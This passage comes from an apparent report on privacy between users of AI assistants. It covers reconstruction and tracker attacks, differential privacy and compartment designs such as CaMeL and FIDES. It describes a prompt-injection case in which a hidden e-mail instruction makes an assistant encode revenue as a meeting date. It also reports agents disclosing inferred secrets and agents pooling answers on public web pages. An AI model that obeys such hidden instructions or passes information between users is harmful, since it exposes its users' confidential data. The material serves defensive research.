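|---|---|---|---|
| Their own records only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| A list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The list and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| The list, past queries and an estimate of what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
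| The list, shared histories and a vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Query histories, the remedy from the 1990s, helped GPT-5 considerably but not Qwen3-32B. The weaker models needed an explicit instruction to consider what the questioner might be trying to learn, and they then refused more harmless requests. Sharing histories and letting any agent veto an answer kept most of the protection and allowed more of the harmless work, but the attacker still learned something in 10% to 14% of the sensitive cases.

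These defences have the same weaknesses as the older ones. All but the simplest relied on a list of sensitive combinations, so somebody had to anticipate each inference. The agents also pooled their histories to guard against a single questioner. If 50 instances each asked one question from unconnected accounts, the shared history would contain nothing to connect them.

An assistant that combines pieces of information can disclose a secret even when nobody is attacking it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. The agent finds a restaurant bill, a calendar entry for lunch with a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then mentions in the report that the user may be looking for another job. In 1,000 invented cases of this kind, six models on average completed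 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Every case contained clues that pointed to a secret, so the 88.6% doesn't estimate how often such disclosures happen in ordinary use. Training a model on examples of safer answers helped more than instructions in the prompt, which helped only slightly.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that traditional access control doesn't fully address this problem, because permission to read two sources doesn't determine who may see what those sources reveal together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys the available defences and recommends information-flow control, the only kind in the survey that covered both leaks from combined answers and inferences across sessions. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through each step, as Bell and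 LaPadula's rules do.

Labels of this kind would work well for the expense report. The draft would carry the labels of the user's calendar and search history, so the system could stop it before it reached the manager. Labels would help much less with the directory, because each of the 50 instances delivers 20 entries that the customer is allowed to have, and the customer can combine the entries on a computer that the provider doesn't control.

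## Query limits, noise and differential privacy

A provider could release only totals and averages instead of individual entries, as statistical agencies often do. But anyone who can choose which totals to request can often work out the individual entries from them.

Suppose five suppliers use the same assistant to price a tender. The assistant won't reveal any individual bid, but it gives the total for any group of three or more. Supplier A asks for the total of all five bids, which is 400, and then for the total from suppliers outside Leeds, which is 310. If supplier B is the only one in Leeds, its bid is 400 − 310 = 90.

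Rival firms can do the same with official statistics. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, repeats Nathan Goldschlag's example of a county with two breweries. If the government publishes the county's total number of brewery workers, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs.

### The tracker attack

A database can refuse to answer questions about very small groups. It must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because subtracting such an answer from the overall total would reveal the few people left out. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that both restrictions together aren't enough to protect individuals' data.

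One example is a database of 12 people at an invented college. It answers only questions that match between 2 and 10 people. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database won't give the total salary of female computer science professors. But a questioner can ask for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and of all women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

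The second group is called a tracker, and this kind works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a "general tracker" that works for everyone. If the database holds *n* records and answers questions about groups of *k* to *n* − *k*, any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. The total *q* for a forbidden small group *C* is then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

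The first two terms count members of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the overall total leaves the total for *C*. The questioner can get the overall total by adding the answers for *T* and for everyone outside *T*. With men as the tracker, Dodd's salary in thousands of dollars is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

Raising *k* helps little. A general tracker can exist as long as *k* is no more than a quarter of the records, and a variant with two trackers works up to a third. At a third, the database refuses questions about roughly two-thirds of possible group sizes. Trackers are also easy to find by guessing. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep its records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user chooses.

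### Limits on overlapping questions

Tracker attacks compare groups that have most of their members in common. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied a rule that limits this overlap. Suppose each question asks for the total of exactly *k* records, any two questions may share at most *r* records, and the questioner already knows *l* of the values. Learning another value then takes at least

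1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r*

questions. If each question covers 100 records and no two share more than one, someone who starts with no values needs at least 100 questions. Dobkin and colleagues give a method that needs at most 199, provided the database has at least 9,901 records. They also prove that no series of such questions can succeed if it has fewer than 5,050.

Looser rules give much less protection. If two questions may share 50 of their 100 records, the minimum falls from 100 questions to three. In a smaller case, suppose four suppliers have bid and the assistant gives the total for any three. The total without supplier B's bid is 235, and the three totals that include it are 240, 245 and 255. Those three add up to 740, which counts B's bid three times and each of the others twice. B's bid is therefore (740 − 2 × 235)/3 = 90.

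Strict rules make a database much less useful. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), point out that a hospital could no longer publish totals both for all its patients and for those who had a particular treatment. The database must also compare each new question with all of the same user's earlier ones. An AI agent can easily ask 199 questions, and, like a limit on entries, the rule fails if several users cooperate.

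Adam and Wortmann also describe software that checks whether a new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal an exact value. The software can still let a user work out a close estimate. For supplier A, learning that B's bid is between 89 and 91 would be almost as useful as learning that it is 90.

### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Adding random errors to the answers makes subtraction less reliable, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors don't protect a database that answers enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of *n* people, each with one secret that is either "yes" or "no". An attacker can tell the people apart by other facts, such as their age and address, and asks how many people in various groups have "yes" as their secret.

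If the database answers this question for every possible group, and no answer is wrong by more than *αn*, the attacker can pick any list of secrets consistent with all of the answers. That list will be wrong about at most 4*αn* people.

To see why, suppose the list is wrong about more than 4*αn* people. More than 2*αn* of them must be wrong in the same direction, for example listed as "no" when the truth is "yes". One of the attacker's questions was about exactly this group. The true count is more than 2*αn*, but the count from the list is zero, so the published answer can't be within *αn* of both. The attacker would therefore have rejected the list.

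For the 40 hauliers, an error of 5% is two firms, so the attacker would correctly infer, for at least 32 of them, whether the firm had asked about delaying. This would take 2⁴⁰ questions, or about 1.1 trillion. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is far more practical because the number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to *n*, but it works only if the errors are well below the square root of *n*, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people.

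A designer can therefore limit the number of answers or make them less accurate. But larger errors don't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues note that a database could answer every question from a random half of its records. No attacker could then reconstruct most of the database, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in that half.

### The Census Bureau's test

The US Census Bureau found that residents' records could be reconstructed from its published tables. For the 2010 census it had swapped some households' records between places and published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) treated the figures in 34 sets of tables as equations and used software to find records that satisfied them. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to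 97 million people, only one set of records of residents' sex, age band, race and ethnicity was possible. An attacker could confirm this from public data alone.

Abowd and colleagues then matched the reconstructed records by block, sex and age to files that contained people's names. This attached a race and ethnicity to each name, and they checked these against the real census answers. They did this once with commercial data from around 2010. To represent a very well-informed attacker, they also did it with identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself.

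| | Commercial data | Census-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| People matched to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Matches with the correct race and ethnicity | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Correct matches as a share of the file | 23.9% | 75.5% |
| Correct matches as a share of all matches | 41.2% | 77.9% |
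| The same share if the attacker guesses each block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |

The last row supports the critics. Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, calculated that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Francis, in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, argued that this kind of guessing isn't an attack, because it uses only the general patterns that a census exists to publish.

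Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities. The later calculations showed that most blocks had only one solution and that no alternative could differ in more than 20.1% of records nationwide, which largely resolves the objection.

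The objection about guessing holds for the national totals but not for people who differ from their neighbours, because guessing the most common answer is always wrong for them. In the blocks with only one solution, Abowd and colleagues inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. That is about 1% of the population, so the clearest evidence of harm concerns far fewer people than the headline figure of 208.5 million. However, the attack used only some of the published tables, and others covered more private matters, such as household relationships.

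The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with differential privacy, a method of adding carefully measured noise. The US Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has since banned the Bureau from adding noise to new statistics. The Bureau must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or merging categories, and may withhold them only as a last resort. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise had led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The order also bans record swapping, the method the Bureau used in 2010.

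Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, argues that the order serves political interests and that merging categories can fail to protect anyone. In Dwork's example, two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company, and the government publishes only totals that cover at least two businesses. Suppose it reports 17 employees for the two businesses in North Bend, 13 for the two bottlers, and 20 for the only two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the other town's bottler. Readers can then calculate that the North Bend brewery employs (17 + 20 − 13)/2 = 12 people.

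### Differential privacy

In Abowd and colleagues' view, census statistics breach a person's confidentiality only if her own answer makes guesses about her better. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, for example, 96.7% of people identified as White in 2020. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if she had never answered the census.

Differential privacy turns this idea into a formal limit. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible results,

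Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A small *ε* means the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. If *ε* is 1, one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. This limit holds whatever else a reader knows and whatever they later do with the result, a guarantee that designers of classified databases did not have.

The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to a number before releasing it. The probability density of noise *x* is

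exp(−|*x*|/*b*)/(2*b*),

where *b* is the scale of the noise. If one person's data can change the true number by at most Δ, setting *b* = Δ/*ε* is enough. Changing that person's data then shifts the whole curve by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/*b*), or exp(*ε*).

### Why the slump stays visible

In the haulage example, 30 of 40 firms have asked whether to delay buying trucks. One firm can change the count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1 gives each firm an *ε* of 1. Suppose an observer knows what the other 39 firms asked and thinks it 50% likely that the last one asked about delaying. After seeing the noisy count, the observer can be at most 73% sure.

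The noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so the published figure will be between 25 and 35 more than 99% of the time, whereas about 12 firms would ask in an ordinary month. A published figure of 30 still multiplies the odds of a slump by about 150,000, compared with 23 million without noise. A truck maker could act on it with almost as much confidence as on the exact count.

The method is designed to hide each firm's contribution and publish the aggregate, but here the aggregate gives the advantage. A 41st haulier that had never used the assistant would be no safer. With the probabilities assumed earlier, an observer's estimate of the chance that this firm was considering a delay would rise from 34% to about 70%. Like the resident of Lincoln County, the firm has suffered no breach by this definition, but the truck maker can now bargain with it more effectively.

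Enough noise could hide the slump, but it would also make the count useless, even to a trade association with a good reason to publish it. Limiting the combined influence of all 40 firms to an *ε* of 1 would take noise of scale 40, as large as the number of firms.

The provider also holds the exact count before adding noise. Each firm could instead randomise its own answer before sending it. With an *ε* of 1, each firm would report truthfully 73% of the time and give the opposite answer otherwise. The provider could correct for the false answers and estimate the count with a standard deviation of about 6, so the slump would still be fairly clear. In any case, an assistant has to read a firm's real question before it can answer.

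### Repeated releases

Privacy losses add up, so if a provider publishes two results from the same data, with limits of *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, the limit for both together is *ε*₁ + *ε*₂. Someone who could request the hauliers' count 100 times, with fresh noise of scale 1 each time, could average the answers and reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.14. The overall limit would then be 100, which gives no protection in practice. A provider therefore has to set a total privacy budget and stop answering when it runs out.

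A small industry uses up this budget quickly. If the provider publishes a count every week and limits each firm's total *ε* for the year to 1, each count gets 1/52 of the budget and needs noise of scale 52, which is more than the number of hauliers. More refined accounting can reduce the noise in a long series if the provider accepts a tiny probability of exceeding the limit.

The same noise would hardly affect a count of a million users. Differential privacy therefore works best for large groups, and the largest providers can publish or sell the most accurate differentially private statistics.

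### Firms with many accounts

Differential privacy protects whatever the provider counts as one person. If the provider counts each account as a person, a firm with several accounts gets a weaker guarantee, because the limit for a group of *g* accounts is *g* × *ε*, a property called group privacy. For a firm with 200 accounts, an *ε* of 1 for each account gives a firm-level limit of 200, which is almost no protection. A firm-level limit of 1 would need an *ε* of 0.005 for each account. A count of accounts would then need noise of scale 200, with a standard deviation of about 283.

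The provider could avoid most of this noise by counting each firm once, however many of its employees asked. It would need to know which accounts belong to each firm, including personal accounts employees use for work. Even then, a firm's secrets may be in other firms' sessions. If a subcontractor and an accountant have both uploaded B's price, protecting B's accounts doesn't limit what the copies they uploaded reveal.

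### Private training of language models

Training can use the same approach. For each user *u* in a batch of *m* users, the software calculates how that user's text would change the weights. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed size *C*, adds the changes together and then adds noise:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (*η*/*m*) × (Σ clip(*g*ᵤ, *C*) + noise).

Here *g*ᵤ is the change computed from user *u*'s text, and *w* and *η* are again the weights and the step size. Shrinking the changes limits each user's influence, and the noise hides what remains of it. The privacy losses from each step add up, so the software has to track the total.

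Differentially private training can work well for small models with many users. In 2018 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained a next-word predictor on text from about 760,000 users, with a privacy guarantee for each user and almost no loss of accuracy. Google later used private training for the models that suggest words on its phone keyboard.

Larger models are harder to train this way. In 2024 Zachary Charles and colleagues, also at Google, fine-tuned models with hundreds of millions of parameters on text from hundreds of thousands of users. These models were far smaller than those behind today's assistants. The researchers compared two ways of protecting a user who contributed many pieces of text. One limited the influence of each piece and then calculated the guarantee for the whole user, and the other limited each user's influence directly. The second usually produced better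 models, especially when the privacy guarantee was strong or the researchers had plenty of computing power.

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, shows how much private training can reduce quality when it covers everything a model learns. Google said the model's quality was similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for an ordinary Google model of similar size. The large loss on trivia makes sense, because limiting what a model can learn from any one text also makes it worse at learning rare facts.

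Even this guarantee doesn't cover whole users. VaultGemma's *ε* of 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a tiny allowance for privacy loss above *ε*. That allowance grows very quickly as the guarantee is extended to more sequences. By the standard formula, the guarantee becomes meaningless for someone whose text fills about 13 sequences, or roughly 10,000 words. A programmer could easily type that much into an assistant in a week.

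A provider could limit the drawbacks of private training by using it only for customers' conversations and training on public text in the usual way. This might also have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute. If OpenAI had trained on Codex sessions with an *ε* of 1 for each user, including both Buckmaster's and Alpöge's sessions could have made the model at most 7.4 times as likely to produce any particular proof as leaving both out. With an *ε* of 0.1 each, the figure would be 1.2. An outside auditor could confirm the limit by checking the training software, without tracing the origin of any idea.

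The hauliers would gain much less. If thousands of hauliers told an assistant that they were delaying purchases, a model could learn this from them collectively, even under a strict limit for each company. A truck maker could then ask the model about demand and get a better forecast, without anyone disclosing what any individual haulier had said.

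## Building compartments into AI assistants

When an assistant's work depends on exact details, the provider can use ordinary software to control which text reaches each instance. Adding noise can hide one customer's contribution to a count or a trained model, but a cost estimator who asks the assistant about a contract needs the exact price.

Suppose an estimator at supplier B tells the assistant to answer the buyer's question about B's bid. The service identifies the estimator, searches B's files and stored notes, and puts what it finds into an instance's context. The instance may use tools, such as a calendar or a web search, before it writes the reply. The service then sends the reply, logs the session, and may keep it for training. The provider can place a check at each of these stages, but every check has a weakness.

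| Stage | Possible check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tie the session to one person, employer and client | One account serves two rivals |
| Retrieval | Fetch only passages that every recipient may read | A file has the wrong permissions |
| Memory | Open only notes that match the session's label | An old note has the wrong label |
| Context | Start a fresh instance for each client | A shared cache leaks through response times |
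| Tool calls | Compare the data's label with whoever receives it | The number or timing of calls carries a message |
| Output | Search the reply for protected text | The reply paraphrases a secret or hints at it |
| Logs | Encrypt them with the customer's key | Someone counted the questions first |
| Training data | Leave the session out, or train a separate model | Earlier sessions are already in the weights |

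Early checks protect more than late ones. If B's price never enters an instance that works for supplier A, no prompt can extract it from that instance, whereas a filter on the output has to recognise the price however it is expressed. But early checks rely on correct identities and permissions. If a company accidentally opens its payroll folder to all staff, its assistant will follow those permissions and give all staff access to the payroll.

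### Checking everyone who will read the answer

A search tool normally checks whether the person asking may read a file. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this isn't enough, because the answer often goes to someone else. In their example, Bob e-mails Alice to arrange a meeting and hides an instruction in the message for her assistant to look up a project's revenue and suggest a date with the same number. The assistant finds revenue of $7 million and drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice approves it because it looks harmless, and a filter that searches for revenue figures would probably pass it too.

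Under their rule, participant-aware access control, the model may see only what everyone who will receive the answer may see. If *R* is the set of people in the exchange, including the person asking, a document *d* may enter the context only if

*R* ⊆ readers(*d*).

The table applies this rule to B's estimator, who wants to write to the buyer and is considering copying in a subcontractor.

| File | Who may read it | Usable in a reply to the buyer | Usable in a reply to both |
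|---|---|---|---|
| Tender form | Estimator, buyer, subcontractor | Yes | Yes |
| B's bid | Estimator, buyer | Yes | No |
| Subcontractor's quote | Estimator, subcontractor | No | No |
| B's cost sheet | Estimator | No | No |

Copying in the subcontractor removes B's bid from the instance's context, so the reply can't reveal it, even in coded form. The estimator can still discuss the bid with the buyer in a separate message, which another instance would draft.

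Sometimes the estimator will select a restricted file to share. Bhatt and colleagues would let the assistant ask for explicit consent if a person reviews each draft, but would require an agent that sends messages by itself to leave the file out. A request for consent might also have alerted Alice, since arranging a meeting doesn't require a revenue report.

The rule covers only the recipients the system knows about. It can't stop the buyer from forwarding the reply. In a shared document, the system checks everyone who has access when the assistant writes, but others may gain access later, so the new text needs its own label that the system can check again before adding a reader.

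### Labels that follow the data

An agent that works for several hours may not know at the start who will receive its results. It can then attach labels to everything it reads and carry them forward. If the agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the people who may read *z* are those who may read both:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

A summary of B's bid and the subcontractor's quote could therefore go only to the estimator. This applies the principle of the Bell–LaPadula write rule to single values inside an agent's work instead of whole files.

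CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the work between two models. One reads the user's request but none of the files or messages, and writes a short program of the steps to take. The other reads the files and messages but can't use tools. The software that runs the program records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and checks a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an e-mail can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the e-mail. The instruction can still corrupt a value, for example by making the other model extract the wrong date.

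Bhatt and colleagues object that the attack on Alice would still work, because it doesn't need to change the planned steps, and that hidden codes can defeat CaMeL's policies. Whether a code gets through depends on the policy. A rule that looks for revenue figures would miss a code like "7 May", but a rule that checks whether Bob is permitted to read everything used in the draft would catch it, because the date inherits the revenue report's label however the model expresses it.

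Labels on values can miss information that the agent's behaviour reveals. If a program requests a web page once for every million dollars of revenue, the website's owner can estimate the revenue by counting the requests, which makes them a covert channel. The CaMeL paper discusses such leaks and describes a stricter mode that also labels steps whose execution depends on a secret.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set that covers e-mail, banking, travel and workplace chat. An agent without CaMeL's protections completed 84%. Requests such as "do whatever this e-mail asks" are especially hard for CaMeL, because the planning model can't read the e-mail.

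FIDES, from Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives all data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trustworthy. The planning model's labels would normally become more restrictive with every file it opened. To limit this, FIDES can store a tool's result in a sealed variable, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading. If the planner needs information from the variable, an isolated model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. This leaves little room for a hidden instruction, though ten such answers could still reveal a price. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with its policies enforced.

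CaMeL and FIDES guarantee that software applies the policy to every tool call, whatever the model outputs, but the policy or the original labels could still be wrong. Both systems are meant mainly to protect a user from hostile text, but the same labels could keep several customers' data apart.

### Tests of shared memory

Memory needs lasting labels because a note an agent writes today may reach someone else next month. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this on MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. They divided 24 agents belonging to one customer into four groups. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself. Every agent then tried to obtain every secret. In 164 of these 192 attempts, the agent was not entitled to the secret. In a separate test, agents searched for ordinary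 facts that another group had shared among its own members.

| Test | Improper attempts that succeeded | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup by record number | 164 of 164 | What a key for the customer's whole store can open |
| Search by meaning | 72 of 164 | Whether search results respect a requested group filter |
| Search for another group's shared facts | 0 of 80 | Whether facts shared in one group reach other groups |

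The researchers tested direct lookup with a key meant to open all of the customer's records, so its perfect score isn't a breach in itself. But when they gave agents individual keys, they found that an agent without permission to read other groups' records could still read them. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only which customer it belonged to. The company fixed this the next day, and all 36 improper lookups in a repeat test failed. The service now returns "not found", so a refusal doesn't confirm that a record exists.

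Search by meaning also missed four of the 28 secrets that agents were entitled to see. The absence of leaks in 80 attempts with separate groups is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 4.6%, and each outsider searched only once for each fact. Margalit and colleagues didn't test whether one customer could reach another's records, which matters most to rival suppliers. Their results are more relevant to a law firm whose teams represent opposing clients under one account.

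The service was better at recording where information came from. The researchers created 50 chains of four notes, with each note based on the one before, and could trace every chain back to its origin and identify every writer. Such records wouldn't prevent a leak, but they would help a customer find out which session caused it.

MemClaw's access rules rely on each memory already having a label. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the labels. It marks each memory as private to one user or public to all of them, and the search index then excludes other users' private memories. When the system looks for duplicates, it compares a new private note only with the same user's earlier ones, because a message that a note already existed could reveal that someone else had written it.

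To test AIM, Johnson and colleagues created MUMBench, a set of 672 invented interactions involving 93 users, in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. The best of five models labelled 96.0% of memories correctly and the worst 89.5%. At 96%, a user with 50 memories would have two wrong labels on average. Some of these errors would only hide useful information, but the index would show everyone any secret that the model had marked public. AIM also has no label for a team or a client, so it couldn't restrict B's bid to the estimator and the buyer.

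*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) combines separate contexts with a check on the output. The software uses a declared policy to determine what each user may see, then runs a separate instance for each user. Before sending a reply, it searches the text for listed secrets and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds one the user may not have. Fan and colleagues tested this in conversations of up to ten turns, in which another model tried to obtain secrets by falsely claiming authority, applying pressure or playing a role.

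With a DeepSeek model, the privacy score rose from 0.926 for a single shared agent to 1.000, where 1 means that no unauthorised user received a listed secret. The share of authorised users who got what they needed also rose, from 60% to 99%. But the privacy score was only 0.932 before the output check, so separate contexts accounted for little of the privacy gain. Some instances must still have had access to secrets that their users weren't allowed to see.

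The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counted a reply as a leak only if it contained a listed string, and the output check removed those same strings. Advice to bid 89 would pass both because it doesn't contain B's price of 90. Separate contexts would give much stronger protection if the software also kept forbidden files out of them, as participant-aware access control does.

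### Separate models and workspaces

Restricting access to files doesn't help once a model has learned their contents. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the same rule to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own documents. A person may use the resulting model only if they may read every document in its training set. If someone from outside the company joins the exchange, the assistant has to switch to a general model.

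A company must then choose between training on more documents and serving more people. Suppose a model trained on 100 documents could serve only the ten employees allowed to read them all, while a model trained on 30 of those documents could serve 200. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the group for which the number of people multiplied by the number of documents they can all read is largest. Here that is the group of 200, which scores 6,000 against 1,000 for the group of ten. Finding the best group can take impractically long, so they try each existing list of permitted readers and keep the best result. Microsoft uses a method based on this idea in Copilot Tuning, which lets large companies fine-tune models on their own files.

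This still leaves a problem for people who are allowed to read several restricted collections. With 40 collections there are over a trillion possible combinations of permissions, and nobody could train a model for each. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to solve this, trains one small add-on for each collection, so 40 collections need only 40 add-ons. When a user starts a session, the software loads only the add-ons that the user is cleared for and combines their predictions. The other add-ons can't leak anything, whatever the user types, because they aren't loaded.

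Combining the add-ons worked only moderately well. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested SecureLLM by having Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, turn questions into queries for three invented databases. With their best method, the queries needed edits averaging 21% of the size of the right answer, compared with 35% for a single model trained on all three databases without access control. The single model answered nearly every question about one database exactly right but almost none that required two or three. The researchers reported exact scores only for such comparison models, so it isn't clear how often SecureLLM gave a fully correct answer. A newer model would probably do better, but a test on three databases is weak evidence of how well the method would work at a company with thousands of document collections.

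Separate add-ons would also make data easier to delete. If supplier B leaves, the provider can delete B's add-on without retraining the shared model, as long as it hasn't used B's files elsewhere.

Some current products give agents separate workspaces rather than separate weights. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and a protected workspace, with a separate check before they act. This should keep one agent's working files away from another's. But each agent works in whatever apps its user connects, so two agents with access to the same folder can still exchange information through it.

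Internet access can also let agents in separate workspaces share information. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had pooled answers on public web pages. A compartment therefore needs checks on what an agent can post as well as on what it can read.

### The provider above its compartments

All of these systems leave the provider in charge of the labels, the software and usually the computers. Confidential computing could restrict what the provider itself can read. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally inspect. It also signs a fingerprint of the software running there, which the customer's device checks before sending anything. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a pilot of this kind in November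 with a small group of business customers.

A fingerprint shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. The provider could write a program that hides customers' secrets in its bills, as Lampson warned, and the hardware would still confirm that this program was running. Somebody outside the company therefore has to inspect the software and publish the fingerprints of approved versions. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the protected area.

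Providers also want to see enough to catch misuse. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*, reports that OpenAI will offer eligible API customers its most capable models without keeping their data. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an automated system will look for patterns across related sessions and send staff only a narrow signal about the type of activity. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, reports that Anthropic instead keeps sessions with its most capable models for 30 days to investigate abuse, which has worried some business customers.

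OpenAI's approach exposes less text, but it doesn't end cross-user flows. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something, and that the hard part is verifying such a system rather than building it. A system that can detect coordinated attacks across accounts could probably also detect hauliers delaying purchases, if someone added that to its list of signals. Customers would need to know what is on the list and be able to check that the provider keeps to it.

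Deleting a conversation limits how long an insider, a court or a thief can obtain it. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, users can delete their memories, conversations and account data. To be effective, deletion has to reach search indexes, backups and any notes derived from the conversation. It can't undo training or retract a count the provider has already sold.

Deleting everything quickly would also destroy evidence, such as the logs and training records that matter in the Navier–Stokes dispute. CBINEWS describes one arrangement in which OpenAI would store the data and the customer would control the encryption key. This could preserve some of the evidence, because the customer could open the records for an investigator, and OpenAI's staff could not read them in the meantime.

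An outside auditor could test the compartments by opening accounts as two rival suppliers, giving an invented price to one, and checking whether the advice to the other changed. This is a practical version of the noninterference test. If 3,000 independent attempts produced no leak, the auditor could be 95% confident that the leak rate for attempts of that kind was below about one in 1,000. Testing from customer accounts wouldn't reveal what the provider's staff did with the price. To find that out, the auditor would need the internal access records, the list of training data and the power to interview employees, much as RealPage's court-appointed monitor has.

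### Agreement without communication

Even perfect compartments can't stop two instances of the same model from reaching the same conclusion. If suppliers A and B use the same assistant, A can predict B's bid without access to B's session. A describes a company like B to its own instance and asks what that company should bid. The answer will probably be close to the advice B received.

In the original tender, A's cost is 40 and it bids 70. Suppose A knows from public sources that B's cost is between 70 and 90, and learns from its own instance that the assistant recommends a bid halfway between cost and 100. B's bid must then be between 85 and 95, so A can bid just under 85 and be certain to win. The buyer pays almost 15 more than before. Part of A's advantage comes from knowing B's cost range, which it could have used without an assistant. But human estimators vary in how they set prices,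 and A can't usually question a copy of B's estimator.

Access rules can't prevent this, because A uses only public facts and its own session. The provider could add randomness to its advice, but A could learn the range by asking repeatedly. Two suppliers that used different models would be harder to predict, unless the models had learned the same pricing rule from the same textbooks.

This also makes leaks harder to prove. If two mathematicians ask the same model about the same equation, it may suggest the same unusual method to both, and each may suspect that the model passed on the other's idea. An investigator would have to run the model with neither person's sessions in its context or training data and see how often it still found the method.

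## What is lost when users are kept apart

Separating users would also prevent some uses of combined information that most users would welcome. A provider that can compare accounts can catch organised abuse, find out where its assistant fails, help people share scarce resources, and use lessons from one customer's work to improve the model for everyone. Some of these benefits require much less information to be shared between accounts than others do.

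### Catching misuse across accounts

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to a covert Russian influence campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes two of the operators. Both promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" whose website consisted largely of copied articles. One also wrote German-language posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente, which criticised Ukraine and the German government. The other made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente, and kept asking for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. According to Fortune (2026), the institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

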